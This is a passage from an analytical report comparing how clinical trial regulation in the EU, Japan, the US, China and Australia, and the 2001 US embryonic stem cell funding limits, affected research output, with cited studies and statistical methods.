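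Applications are also a poor measure of how much research was done, because a trial in ten countries produces ten applications. Multinational trials were about a quarter of all trials but accounted for some 60 percent of applications. Companies told ICREL that they were spreading their trials over more countries and hospitals while recruiting only slightly more patients. Some of the 11 percent rise in applications may therefore come from filing the same research in more countries. Nobody can check this against the number of separate trials, because the EU had no common database before May 2004.

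*Effect of European Clinical Trials Directive on academic drug trials in Denmark* (2008) covered a longer period, examining applications to the national regulator from 1993 to 2006. Academic and company trials declined at the same steady rate, with no noticeable change after 2004. Company trials already followed Good Clinical Practice, so the matching decline suggests that extending that standard to academic trials did not cause their decline.

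The researchers believed that Denmark differed from Austria, where academic research had declined, because Danish universities had set up support units by 1999. These units help academics meet the standard for free, the researchers explained in Outsourcing-Pharma's *EU’s Clinical Trial Directive ‘put no brake on trials’* (2008).

Later Danish figures show that the result of such a study depends heavily on the year it ends. According to the Danish Health and Medicines Authority's *Annual report 2013*, academic researchers applied to run 89 trials in 2005, 63 in 2007 and 129 in 2013. A study that ended in 2007 would have found a 29 percent drop in academic applications, but by 2013 they were 45 percent above their 2005 level. Company applications fell by 23 percent between 2005 and 2013.

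### One directive, six results

*Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann, 2012) compared the six EU countries that each authorized more than 500 drug trials a year. The table gives Hartmann's annual growth rates for all applications and his three-year averages before and after each country changed its law. The percentages in brackets are calculated from his averages.

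| Country | All applications, change per year, 2001–2009 | Academic applications per year, before and after | Company applications per year, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | +5.0% | 153 → 260 (+70%) | 433 → 479 (+11%) |
| Spain | +2.5% | 130 → 104 (−20%) | 446 → 556 (+25%) |
| Netherlands | −1.9% | 292 → 246 (−16%) | 405 → 351 (−13%) |
| Germany | −2.3% (not significant) | 197 → 259 (+31%) | 1,300 → 1,170 (−10%) |
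| France | −3.0% | 310 → 247 (−20%) | 885 → 727 (−18%) |
| United Kingdom | −5.3% | 592 → 256 (−57%) | 656 → 576 (−12%) |

In France and the Netherlands, academic trials fell only slightly more than company trials, much as in Denmark. Either the directive burdened both groups about equally or something else was reducing trials of every kind. Academic trials fared far worse than company trials in Britain and Spain, and far better in Italy. Germany's recorded increase in academic trials is doubtful, because many small academic studies did not have to be reported to the regulator before August 2004 and so are missing from the earlier count.

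Italy had softened the directive for academics. Its law recognized non-commercial sponsors, waived their fees and made special provision for the cost of trial drugs. The government also took 5 percent of drug companies' promotional budgets to pay for independent research. Academic trials had been growing since 2001, before these measures began, so they can't explain all of the increase. In 2009 a new decree set minimum insurance requirements for trials, and many institutions limited the number of trials their staff could start. Academic trials fell that year for the first time in the period, although the directive had not changed. This is some of the best evidence that fixed costs discourage academic trials, but it covers only one year.

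Britain also added burdens of its own. The National Health Service introduced new research governance rules at about the same time, the ethics committee system changed, and many local health service bodies set up their own scientific committees. Woods said in 2005 that he could not tell which change had caused the fall in new trials. The number of new trials steadied for a while after 2006, when the health department began issuing standard contracts for trials. Hartmann assumes the contracts helped.

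Academic trials did not fall in all six countries, which suggests that the directive did not impose a large and unavoidable loss. The loss seems to have depended on what each government added to the directive and on whether anyone helped academics pay to comply with it. The help itself cost money, since Danish universities and hospitals paid for the support units and Italian drug companies paid the levy.

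National totals can also hide a change in the kind of research doctors do. *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients* reports that German regulators' statistics do not really support the 25 percent decline that the EU later cited when proposing to replace the directive. But trials by the German-speaking countries' childhood cancer society, which test better ways to use existing treatments, fell from 33 in 2002 to 2 in 2017, while its clinical registries grew from 1 to 28. Registries are an inferior substitute because they only record what happens to patients, and without random assignment it is much harder to learn which treatment works better. In Finland, drug trials without a commercial sponsor fell from about 90 in 2002 to 40 in 2010, according to *Clinical research in Finland in 2002 and 2007*.

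Europe did lose ground to other countries. Hartmann reports that over roughly the same decade trial applications grew by about 7 percent a year in the United States and by 30 percent or more in China and South Korea, which had started late. Even Italy, the fastest-growing of his six countries, grew more slowly than the United States. The directive may have contributed, but growth rates elsewhere don't show how fast applications in Europe would have grown without it.

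### Japan's Clinical Trials Act

Japan changed its law after a fraud involving valsartan, a blood pressure drug. Several industry-funded university trials had reported that the drug had additional benefits. In 2013 it emerged that data had been falsified and that an industry employee had worked on the research without disclosing his affiliation. At the time, only ethical guidelines without legal force covered academic trials of this kind.

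Japan's Clinical Trials Act took effect on April 1, 2018. It applies mainly to "specified clinical trials," which are academic trials funded by the product's manufacturer or testing a drug or device for an unapproved use. A government-certified board must review each trial, and the investigators must submit their plan to the health ministry and declare conflicts of interest. Sato, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Investigator-Initiated Clinical Studies at a University Hospital*, note that researchers can't use the results to get a product approved, even though the paperwork in some respects exceeds the international standard.

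*Impact of the Clinical Trials Act on Noncommercial Clinical Research in Japan* (Tsutsumi et al., 2022) measured the effect with an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line to the months before a change and another to the months after. The gap between the lines at the changeover is the change in level, and the difference between their slopes is the change in trend. The paper used 16,455 studies from the main academic registry, with start dates between April 2015 and March 2019.

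Before the Act, the monthly number of new studies was rising by 1.6 each month. It dropped by 40.8 when the Act took effect, then fell by another 13.3 each month. That decline could not have lasted, since it would have ended all new research in a little over two years. The average number of new studies fell from 364 a month before the Act to 280 after it, or by 23 percent.

Part of this drop might only reflect trials moving to a new registry, which the government had opened for trials under the Act and the team did not include. The team argued that registration there began only in April 2019 and that just six studies from their period appeared only in the new registry. Taruno, Oba and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of the Clinical Trials Act 2018 on clinical trial activity*, used both registries and found that registration in the new one had begun earlier. But they counted only 22 specified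 trials there in the first six months, fewer than four a month, so the move between registries can explain at most about a tenth of the initial drop of 40.8.

More trials could have moved later in the year. According to a survey cited by Sato and colleagues, the certified boards had reviewed 349 new specified trials by October 2019. If all of these had started in the first year and none had appeared in the old registry, they would account for about a third of the roughly 1,000 missing studies. The true share must be smaller, because the 349 trials were reviewed over 19 months.

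When the team downloaded the data may matter more. They did so on April 1, 2019, the day after the last month they studied. Any studies that researchers registered late would be missing, and most of those would be from the final months. Late registration could therefore produce a downward trend even if the Act had no effect. The drop in level is more trustworthy because it occurs a year before the download.

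The team's totals also allow a comparison between types of study:

| Type of study | New studies per month before the Act | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 257 | 187 | −28% |
| Observational and other | 106 | 94 | −12% |
| Up to 100 participants | 271 | 208 | −23% |
| More than 100 participants | 92 | 72 | −21% |
| Self-funded | 122 | 82 | −33% |
| Funded by for-profit organizations | 69 | 58 | −16% |
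| Funded by Japanese government offices | 42 | 40 | −6% |

The Act did not regulate observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning a treatment. The number of these studies still fell by 12 percent, so something besides the Act was probably reducing the count too. Interventional studies fell by about 16 percentage points more. That difference may overstate the Act's effect, because Taruno and colleagues write that some researchers ran observational studies to avoid the Act, which would have raised the number of studies in the comparison group.

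Tsutsumi and colleagues concluded that small studies suffered most, as the fixed-cost argument predicts. But this is true only in absolute numbers, because about three quarters of the studies were small to begin with. Small and large studies fell by nearly the same proportion. The source of funding made much more difference. Self-funded studies fell by a third, while government-funded studies hardly fell. The fixed-cost argument therefore seems right about researchers without money but wrong, in Japan, about small studies as such.

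Taruno and colleagues counted 577 specified trials in the new registry and 5,068 interventional trials in the old one, over a period that ends in either March or September 2020 (the paper gives both dates). Registrations of specified trials rose from almost nothing and leveled off in late 2019, while registrations in the old registry declined. They concluded that the Act had reduced the total number of interventional trials. Their data can't establish this, because the count begins on the day the Act took effect and they warn against adding the two registries together. The COVID-19 pandemic also reduced registrations in the old registry in 2020.

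Records from a single hospital avoid the registry problem. Sato and colleagues counted every new interventional study at Tokushima University Hospital, whichever board had reviewed it. There were 55, 41 and 55 in the three years before the Act, then 42 and 40 in the two years after it. The yearly average fell by 19 percent, although both later counts were close to the 41 studies in 2016.

Some of the national decline was probably temporary. Ito, Yamamoto and Nakamura (2022), in *What Has Happened Since the Implementation of the Clinical Trials Act?*, point out that trials already under way needed new approval under the Act, which kept research staff busy in the first year. A network of large cancer trial groups ran fewer trials that year. The number later rose again, but this required more money and staff. Smaller institutions may not have recovered so easily.

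Together, the Japanese figures suggest that the Act reduced the country's new academic interventional studies by between a tenth and a fifth in the first year, though the lasting reduction could be much smaller. The studies behind these figures did not measure whether the Act prevented another case like valsartan. Similarly, ICREL's survey of academic sponsors was not designed to show whether the European directive had made patients safer.

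### Europe's second attempt

In 2014, the EU adopted a regulation to replace the directive, and it began to apply in January 2022. The regulation binds every member state directly, without 27 national versions. Sponsors apply through one EU portal, and the countries involved in a trial assess it together. According to the Danish Health and Medicines Authority, the regulation also adjusts the paperwork to the trial's risk, shortens assessment times, simplifies safety reports and includes specific rules for emergencies. Most of these changes address complaints academics had made about the directive.

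Researchers and governments are still asking for further changes to the rules. *Academic treatment optimization studies in oncology and internal medicine* proposes a "risk- and burden-adapted" framework for academic trials of existing treatments, which often need many hospitals but have no commercial backing. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would amend the EU's clinical trials regulation to speed up approval of multinational trials.

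Some countries have acted on their own to make trials cheaper or faster. Greece halves its regulator's fees for non-commercial sponsors, according to ACT EU, the EU's program to encourage clinical trials. This lowers one fixed cost, but sponsors still have to pay for insurance, monitoring and staff. Denmark is trying to attract companies, and Invest in Denmark's *Denmark sets a new EU benchmark for clinical trial timelines* advertises a new 14-day assessment time.

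## Whether faster approval draws first trials abroad

Academic doctors usually run trials where their patients are, but a drug company can choose the country. It has the most choice for a *first-in-human trial*, the first test of a new treatment in people, which usually needs only a few dozen volunteers. American officials say that companies are taking these trials to China and Australia, where they can start sooner. This is the strongest current argument that oversight weakens a country's scientific position, and it is partly right. Some American companies go abroad first to save time and money, more often to Australia than to China. But China's rise has come mostly from Chinese companies testing their own drugs at home, and ethics boards account for only a small part of the American delay.

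### Three routes to a first trial

Before a first trial in the United States, a company tests the drug's toxicity in animals and works out how to manufacture it reliably. It can also ask the FDA for a pre-IND meeting, where officials advise it on what its trial application should contain. In its Operation TrialBlazer plan of June 2026, HHS reports an average of 380 days between a company's request for this meeting and its application, with a range of almost 700 days. Companies often wait up to 60 days for the meeting and presumably spend most of the remaining time on studies and paperwork. The FDA then reviews the application for 30 days. After that, IRB approval, hospital contracts and other preparations can take up to 13 more months.

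In China, a trial can go ahead if the drug regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, or about 12 weeks. The regulator began testing a faster process in July 2024, according to CCFDIE's *Policy Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing of the Review and Approval* (2025). In September 2025, it added a permanent 30-working-day channel. TMTPost's *China Accelerates Innovative Drug Approvals to Counter U.S. Sanctions* reports that the channel is open to chemical drugs, biologics and traditional Chinese medicines that meet certain criteria. The draft rule favored government-supported drugs with clear clinical value and some medicines for children with cancer or rare diseases, according to Fierce Biotech's *China proposes shorter clinical trial reviews in efforts to accelerate drug development*.

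The FDA's own review is quicker than the Chinese regulator's, although HHS calls the review times in the three countries comparable. China's fast channel takes 30 working days, or about six weeks, and review takes twice as long for drugs that do not qualify for it.

China saves time in the steps before and after the regulator's review. Companies that use the fast channel must promise to start their trial within 12 weeks. HHS says the 12 weeks start when a company applies, but according to the application form from the Chinese regulator, NMPA (2025), they start at approval. Companies must also submit paperwork from the hospital's project approval and contract review with the form, so they have to begin that work before the regulator decides.

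Australia lets most first trials skip the regulator's review. Under its Clinical Trial Notification scheme, an ethics committee approves the trial and the company then notifies the regulator. HHS says trials can begin in fewer than 70 days after the company finishes its protocol. That figure comes from a 2016 white paper by Novotech, a contractor that runs trials for drug companies. But the plan itself gives a range of 6 to 12 weeks for getting trial sites ready, and 12 weeks is already 84 days. Ethics review alone took an average of 77 days in New South Wales in 2012. A well-prepared company can probably start a trial in Australia within 70 days, but most studies there probably take longer.

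| Step | United States | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the application | 380 days on average from the request for a pre-IND meeting | 50–70% faster than the rest of the world, counted from early discovery | No figure |
| Approval to start | 30 days | 30 working days in the fast channel, 60 otherwise | 21–28 days at best |
| Ethics review, contracts and site preparation | Up to 13 months | Trial must start within 12 weeks of approval in the fast channel | 6–12 weeks to prepare sites |
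| Completing a Phase 1 trial | Up to two years | Nine months | No figure |

The table exaggerates the American disadvantage, because it compares maximum times in the United States with promises and best cases elsewhere. The last row, from FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), unlike the others, includes the trial itself, which takes longer when patients are hard to find. BioCentury's *Speed of China’s early clinical trials raises bar for Western biotechs* (2025) names faster recruitment as the biggest factor in China's speed. China has many patients with a given disease, and some specialized hospitals there can each enroll hundreds of them. Changing American approval rules would not give an American hospital that many patients.

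### How much of the delay is ethics review

The 380-day average, the 30-day review and the 13-month maximum add up to about 26 months. An ethics board that took 60 days, Mount Sinai's median for full-board review, would account for about 7 percent of that total and about 15 percent of the 13 months after the FDA's review. Drug companies often pay independent boards, which advertise reviews of about a week, or 1 percent of the total.

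However, the animal tests and manufacturing checks that come before a first trial also protect volunteers, and they take far longer than the board's review. In *The Coming Crisis in US Biopharma Research*, written testimony to a House committee, the biotech investor Gimenez (2026) blames "exhaustive and often duplicative" animal testing for 12 to 18 months of delay.

HHS gives examples of work that companies could skip. Some submit more than six months of data on how well a drug keeps, although the FDA needs only enough to cover the planned trial. Others describe the manufacturing process they would use for commercial sales, which is unnecessary for the small batches in a first trial. The FDA says its existing guidance wasn't written specifically for Phase 1, and that companies send too much because they fear the agency will put their trial on hold. HHS expects companies could save up to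 6 to 12 months by supplying only what a first trial needs.

If this is right, clearer instructions could remove months of delay without making volunteers less safe. But the estimate is a forecast by the government, which is promoting the reform. A cautious company may also keep running extra tests after the FDA clarifies its requirements, because a hold could cost it more than the tests.

Contracts are another large part of the delay. HHS reports that hospitals and companies can take from two weeks to several months to agree on a budget. The National Cancer Institute recommends that hospitals get a study ready within 90 days, but some take well over 160. HHS blames frequent protocol changes, poor communication and technology problems, among other things. A protocol change may also send the study back to the ethics board.

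Some of the delay comes from doing these steps one after another. Some American boards wait for the FDA's 30 days to pass before they review a protocol. If the board then takes 60 days, the total wait is 90 days, compared with 60 if both reviews start together. BioCentury's *Where TrialBlazer puts FDA ahead* (2026) compared the American plan with measures already in force in China and found China still faster where reviews and trial preparation run in parallel. The United States could also run them in parallel without dropping any safeguards, though companies would waste some money preparing for trials that the FDA then stopped.

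### Whose trials are in China

China took the lead in Phase 1 trials in 2021, and in 2025 it had 31 percent of the world's Phase 1 starts, against 27 percent for the United States. Other figures in the debate differ, often because they measure other things. HHS's 39 percent is China's share of trials of every phase registered in 2024. *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation* (Bollyky, 2026) puts China at roughly 30 percent of trial starts that year. Bollyky, a health specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave it as testimony to a House hearing in July. Gimenez counts about 7,700 Chinese trials and 6,200 American ones in 2025.

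Public registries can include academic studies and tests of surgery or herbal medicine that a drug-industry database leaves out. A registered trial may also start a year later, or never. A trial that runs in several countries can be counted once overall or once for each country. If the world ran ten trials and each had sites in both China and the United States, each country would take part in 100 percent of the trials but have 50 percent of the country starts. A writer who compares a registry figure with one from an industry database can therefore report a large rise or fall that never happened.

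The growth in China's trials is real by any count, and it includes novel drugs as well as copied ones. *From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026) studied trials in China and the United States using an industry database. SCCEI's *China Is Now a Global Drug Innovation Powerhouse*, a Stanford summary of the study, reports that three measures of novel trials in China rose by 49 to 123 percent relative to the United States. Licensing deals with multinational companies doubled compared with 2015.

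Most of this research came from Chinese companies rather than American ones. In 2025, 89 percent of Chinese companies' Phase 1 trial sites were in China, compared with about 5 percent of American companies' sites and a similar share of European companies' sites. Barwick and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the increase in company trials since 2015 to domestic firms, while the number of trials run by multinational companies stayed fairly flat.

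Still, a small number of moved trials can change the ranking. Suppose American companies account for 40 of every 100 Phase 1 starts in the world, and 5 percent of those, or two trials, take place in China. If both would otherwise have taken place in the United States, moving them back would turn China's lead of 31 to 27 into a tie at 29. American trials in China could therefore explain why China ranks first today, but not the rise Bollyky describes, from 1 percent of trial starts in 2009 to roughly 30 percent in 2024.

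### Why Chinese companies test more drugs

Gimenez makes the strongest accusation about ethics. He says China produces human data two to five times faster than the United States, and 30 to 50 percent more cheaply, because its system is "devoid of Western ethical and regulatory constraints." He points to trials by Western companies in military hospitals and in Xinjiang, where he thinks credible consent is practically non-existent. Trials without credible consent would be wrong whether or not they saved time. But he doesn't say how many of these trials there are or how much faster they run, and he acknowledges that his firm has no direct experience of Chinese biotech. He also blames high interest rates, American drug-price negotiations and expiring patents for the weakness of American biotech.

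China requires applicants for the NMPA fast channel to submit a draft consent form and a plan for managing risks, but hospitals may not follow these documents. Experts at a Duke University meeting worried about varying standards of consent and limited patient autonomy abroad, according to DCRI's *As Early-Phase Trials Move Overseas, Experts Urge the U.S. to Act* (2026).

*Investigator-initiated trials*, also called academic trials, offer better evidence that lighter rules speed up Chinese research. In China, some of them can begin with only a hospital's approval. HHS says China uses them for cell and gene therapies, stem cells and drugs that carry radiation to tumors. A researcher with an interest and money can give patients a new treatment while a comparable American trial "might wait years to start." HHS concedes that oversight and quality control suffer somewhat. The United States could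 match this speed only by giving up a layer of review. HHS doesn't estimate how many of China's trials use this route, so its contribution to the country's rise is unknown.

Barwick and colleagues found that health insurance was a more important cause. Before 2016, China's national insurance mostly covered generic drugs, and patients paid the full price of new ones. The government then began covering new drugs if their makers cut prices. Prices of the covered drugs fell by half on average, but so many more patients could afford them that revenue from covered cancer drugs rose by 500 percent. This gave Chinese companies that developed new cancer drugs a large market at home.

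To test this explanation, the researchers compared 332 categories of disease. Trials increased most where insurance had added the most drugs, and did not increase systematically where it had added none. The researchers attributed 43 percent of the growth in cancer trials between 2016 and 2024 (about 439 of 1,004 additional trials) to the insurance reform. Scientific knowledge and researchers returning from the United States accounted for another 24 percent. Faster approval, international standards and industrial subsidies together accounted for less than 1 percent.

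These numbers leave about a third of the growth unexplained. Some of the relationship could also run from trials to insurance, because a disease with many promising drugs will have more trials and, a few years later, more drugs for the insurer to cover. The comparison with categories that gained no coverage doesn't rule this out.

In VoxDev's *How China became a global pharmaceutical powerhouse* (2026), the same researchers attribute more to faster approval, estimating that a 2015 reform of trial applications raised trial counts by 8 percent. This estimate seems to cover all diseases, while the figure of less than 1 percent covers only the growth in cancer trials after 2016, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Even 8 percent is small compared with an increase of 172 percent relative to the United States.

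*Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) found a stronger effect from China's 2015 reform, which drew on American practice and aimed to clear a backlog of applications. The paper compared categories of drugs between 2012 and 2021. Applications and trials surged in the categories where approval times had improved, and the reform attracted innovative new firms. This is good evidence that slow approval can hold back research. But the comparison can't show how much of China's total growth in trials came from faster approval, because it leaves out whatever raised trials in every category.

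Both studies can be right, and neither implies that the United States would gain much from a quicker FDA review. According to Bollyky, further reforms from 2018 cut Chinese approval times from years to months, and then to weeks. Removing a wait of years could make a previously unviable drug company viable. The American review already takes only 30 days, so the United States has no such wait to remove.

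Bollyky himself gives much of the credit to Chinese industrial policy, including tax holidays, cheap loans, discounted land and biotech hubs. Barwick and colleagues disagree, because trials grew just as quickly among companies based outside the cities chosen for Made in China 2025, the main industrial plan. This comparison is a fair test of the subsidies to those cities, but a weaker test of national tax breaks or loans, which could have helped companies everywhere.

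HHS cites the insurance study in its plan to support a sentence about how quickly Chinese companies prepare their applications. The passage does not mention that the study found approval reform to be a minor cause of the growth in trials.

### What American companies gain by leaving

Speed and cost can explain why an American company would run its first trial in Australia, but Chinese insurance cannot. Small, young companies start more than three quarters of new Phase 1 trials, and many depend on investors who release money in stages. Early results in people may bring in the next payment, or show that the drug doesn't work before the company has spent more on it.

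American rules make this strategy possible. Bollyky explains that since 2008, the FDA has accepted data from foreign trials it did not authorize in advance. The trial must follow Good Clinical Practice, including independent ethics review, and the FDA must be able to inspect it. A company can therefore test its drug in Melbourne under Australian rules while it finishes the animal studies and manufacturing data for its American application, then use the Australian results to support that application.

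The United States loses the first trial and some of the jobs that go with it, but often gets the later trials and the sales. It is still the market drug companies most want to enter. Gimenez fears a larger loss over time, as hospitals without early trials lose their best researchers and then their ability to run later trials. His testimony contains no evidence that this has happened, though it could.

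Price complicates the comparison between countries. Bollyky says that early trials in China cost a third to a half of what they cost in the United States, while Gimenez's estimate implies half to 70 percent. On either estimate, a company might choose China even if approval took equally long in both countries. Australia offers substantial tax incentives and simpler contracts, according to DCRI. No study appears to separate the effect of these savings from that of a faster start.

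### Whether speed requires weaker protection

Australia is the more common destination for American companies that run their first trial abroad, which suggests that they are not mainly looking for weak protection of trial participants. An ethics committee there must approve each trial, and the regulator can inspect trials or intervene in them. Attendees at the Duke meeting also credited Australia with a reputation for high-quality data.

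Australia has removed the national regulator's review before a trial starts, so ethics committees have to judge a new drug's risks on their own. This could be dangerous if a committee lacks the expertise to understand an unfamiliar treatment. Bollyky suggests that Congress consider a similar route only for well-understood types of drug or first trials that add little risk. He would also copy Australia's single national application. Australia's system shows that a country can keep consent, ethics review and inspection and still let trials start quickly. Finding out whether its volunteers are as safe as those in the United States would require comparing how often each country's trials injure them.

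China is harder to defend on this point. Bollyky cites 2,732 FDA inspections of trial conduct between January 2016 and July 2023, of which 20 took place in China and 2,541 in the United States. These inspections concerned applications to sell drugs, so they are weak evidence of how carefully Chinese hospitals run first trials. More seriously, the FDA may not know about a first trial in China until the company submits the results, when it is too late to protect the volunteers. (Doubts about Chinese data have also hurt Chinese companies in the American market.) Bollyky concludes that the FDA could best improve its oversight by having more first trials take place in the United States. If he is right, an American rule that drives first trials to China can leave volunteers less protected overall, even if it protects the ones in America.

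### The American reforms so far

Much of Operation TrialBlazer concerns preparing the application, where American companies lose the most time. The FDA has published a web page on common misunderstandings about manufacturing data and opened a telephone line for questions about Phase 1. It has also issued draft guidance that would reduce animal testing for several types of drug. The FDA is still considering its single-board rule, which would not help a first trial at one hospital.

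The most ambitious measure is the Expedited IND Pilot, which the FDA opened to applications on September 15 (FDA, 2026). Companies in the pilot work with a university, hospital network or research contractor that advises them on the application. The FDA reviews each part as it becomes ready, so it can point out problems before the 30-day review begins. The agency also hopes to shorten the steps after its own review, including ethics approval and contracts.

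Drug companies had asked for clearer guidance on what the outside institutions would do, according to RAPS's *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA’s expedited IND pilot*. Applications closed on October 30. In November the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said there was significant interest in the pilot, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*. It is too early for results. Companies volunteer for the pilot, and the FDA's partners will probably prefer promising drugs, so a fair evaluation will need to compare participants with similar companies outside it.

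Reviewing an application in pieces also takes more staff time, and the FDA has lost staff. Bollyky reported in July that staffing had fallen by 18 percent at its main drug center and 16 percent at its center for biologics since the start of the 2025 fiscal year. FDD's *HHS Proposes Clinical Trial Reform To Catch Chinese Biotech Sector* (2026) adds that unpredictable decisions could cancel out the gains. It cites a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA at first refused to consider in February and the agency's advisers recommended in June. A company choosing where to run a trial may care more about such surprises than about a few weeks of review.

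In September, China published a plan for its drug industry that calls for "a major leap" in competitiveness by 2030 (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026, *HHS seeks to speed up clinical trials*). Two months later the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the American industry's lobby, responded with a seven-part plan. It calls for faster drug development, better trial infrastructure, more investment, better support for research and a White House office to coordinate it all (Wu, 2026, *BIO unveils plan for US to remain biotech’s ‘global leader’*).

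## What limits on embryonic stem cell research did to national output

In August 2001, the United States ruled out federal money for research on any new *human embryonic stem cells* (hESCs), which come from early embryos and can become any type of cell in the body. American research on hESCs seems to have fallen well behind for about three years and then mostly caught up, as private donors and later state governments funded the work. Countries with stricter laws did worse, although their laws were probably not the only reason.

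### The policy of August 2001

Scientists obtain hESCs from an embryo a few days old, often one left over from fertility treatment, and destroy the embryo in the process. The cells keep dividing in the laboratory, and scientists call the descendants of one embryo's cells a *line*. A line can supply many laboratories for years, so a scientist can study hESCs without destroying another embryo.

James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cell lines in 1998, with money from the biotechnology company Geron. A 1996 law, the Dickey-Wicker amendment, barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. Government lawyers then concluded that the law did not cover research on cells already extracted. NIH invited grant applications in 2000, but the new George W. Bush administration halted the review before NIH had awarded any grants.

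On August 9, 2001, President Bush limited federal grants to research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. States, charities and companies could still fund research on any line. NIH approved 78 lines, but *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) reports that only 21 were fit for use and that scientists actively used just four.

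The policy provided the first federal grants for hESC research, so it was restrictive only compared with what scientists had expected. Congress voted to loosen the limits in 2006 and 2007, but Bush vetoed both bills (Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, 2012, *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*). Barack Obama repealed the policy in March 2009. The 1996 law stayed in force, so federal grants still could not pay for making new lines.

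### A loss of 35 to 40 percent

Hardly anyone had published on hESCs before 2001, so a simple count of papers before and after the policy is nearly useless. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, started instead from the papers that later research would have to build on. They took 16 core hESC papers from a list that NIH compiled in June 2001 and, for comparison, 51 core papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off individual genes. Both fields began to grow rapidly in 1998 after American breakthroughs, but the government did not restrict RNA interference.

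For each core paper, they counted the new articles that cited it every year from 1996 to 2007, separately for American and foreign authors. They treated these articles as research that built on the core paper. The method is difference-in-differences with an extra comparison: it asks whether American citations changed relative to foreign ones after the policy, and whether they changed more for hESCs than for RNA interference. In simplified notation, their equation is:

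log(expected citations) = a + b + c + d₁·HESC·Y2001 + d₂·HESC·Y2002–07 + g₁·US·HESC·Y2001 + g₂·US·HESC·Y2002–07

Here *a* accounts for some core papers attracting more citations than others. The terms *b* and *c* adjust for the calendar year and the age of the core paper, separately for American and foreign citations. HESC equals 1 for a core hESC paper and 0 for one on RNA interference, US equals 1 for American citations, and each Y equals 1 in the years in its label. The *d* terms account for changes that affected hESC research everywhere, so *g₁* and *g₂* measure the additional American change.

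The estimate for *g₂* was −0.530. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means that American citations ran at e^(−0.530), or 59 percent, of the expected level, a loss of 41 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 35 to 40 percent.) For 2001 the estimate was −0.718, a loss of 51 percent. Furman and colleagues then split the later years in two and tried other comparison groups:

| American loss or gain in hESC research | Against RNA interference | Against other articles in the same journals | Against other stem cell research |
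|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −51% | −37% | −28% (not significant) |
| 2002–2003 | −59% | −46% | −36% |
| 2004–2007 | −29% | −23% | +5% (not significant) |

In the main comparison, American research was lowest in 2003, at 40 percent of the expected level. By 2007 it had risen to 79 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from a full recovery. But the margin of error for 2007 runs from nearly half below the expected level to a fifth above it, so a sizable loss could have persisted.

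The country's top 25 universities lost about 33 percent of their output on average and almost fully recovered after 2003, while other institutions lost 46 percent and had not fully recovered by 2007. The policy required researchers to keep work on ineligible lines separate from anything with federal funding, and rich universities could raise private money to pay for the duplicate laboratories. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, founded in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners dropped only in 2001, while purely American papers fell further.

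### Doubts about the size of the loss

The timing of the early drop weakens the case that Bush's August 2001 announcement caused it. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most papers from 2001 came from work that had begun before August. They attribute the early drop to uncertainty around the 2000 election. Scientists may well have held back while they waited for a decision, but they had no federal hESC grants to lose yet. Another possible explanation is that foreign laboratories took up the new cells quickly.

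The estimate also double-counts any research that the policy drove abroad, which would exaggerate the American loss. Some research may well have moved. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) cites interviews in China, India and Brazil in which several people called the field a strategic opening because of American reluctance.

The measured loss in hESC research is smaller when the comparison is with other stem cell research than when it is with RNA interference. Furman and colleagues distrust the stem cell comparison because hESC scientists could easily switch to mouse cells or adult cells. But switching would have added American papers to the comparison group and made the hESC loss look bigger. Either the United States was losing ground in stem cell research generally, for reasons unrelated to the policy, or the policy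 hurt work on other stem cells too. In the first case, the comparison with RNA interference exaggerates the damage.

### A steady share of the world's papers

Vakili and colleagues counted 1,847 hESC papers published from 1999 through 2010. The United States accounted for 34 percent of them, the same as its share of RNA interference papers. Its share of other stem cell papers was 31 percent going back to 1980 and 29 percent over the same years as the hESC count. The researchers concluded that the policy had no significant overall effect on American hESC research after a brief lag in the early 2000s. The results were similar when they gave more weight to highly cited papers.

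A stricter count, limited to original experiments on the cells, also shows no decline in the American share. American groups published 41.2 percent of these papers from 2002 through 2006 and 41.6 percent from 2007 through 2011, according to *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012). American papers from 2007 to 2010 averaged 12.6 citations a year, against 9.5 for the field as a whole.

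Much of the apparent conflict with Furman and colleagues comes from the small number of early papers. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers in Vakili's count appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. If the policy had halved American output in those years, the United States would have lost about 14 papers, and its share for the whole period would have dropped by half a percentage point. A severe loss in 2002 and 2003 would therefore barely change the total, but it shows clearly in the results of Furman and colleagues, who estimated those years separately.

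The two teams also measured different things. An article can cite a core hESC paper but describe an experiment with mouse cells. Furman and colleagues list about 3,800 citing articles from ten leading countries for the years after 2001, though they may count an article more than once if it cited several core papers. Moon and Cho's keyword search found only 993 hESC articles worldwide from 1998 through 2008, so the citation count must include a great deal of research that never used the cells. In 2003, the worst year in Furman's estimates, American groups published 14 of the 31 experimental papers in Löser's count, or 45 percent.

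Löser and colleagues object to RNA interference as a comparison because any competent biology laboratory could use it, while hESCs were scarce, hard to keep alive and required special training. But foreign laboratories faced the same difficulties with hESCs, so the objection matters only if American laboratories were unusually quick to adopt RNA interference.

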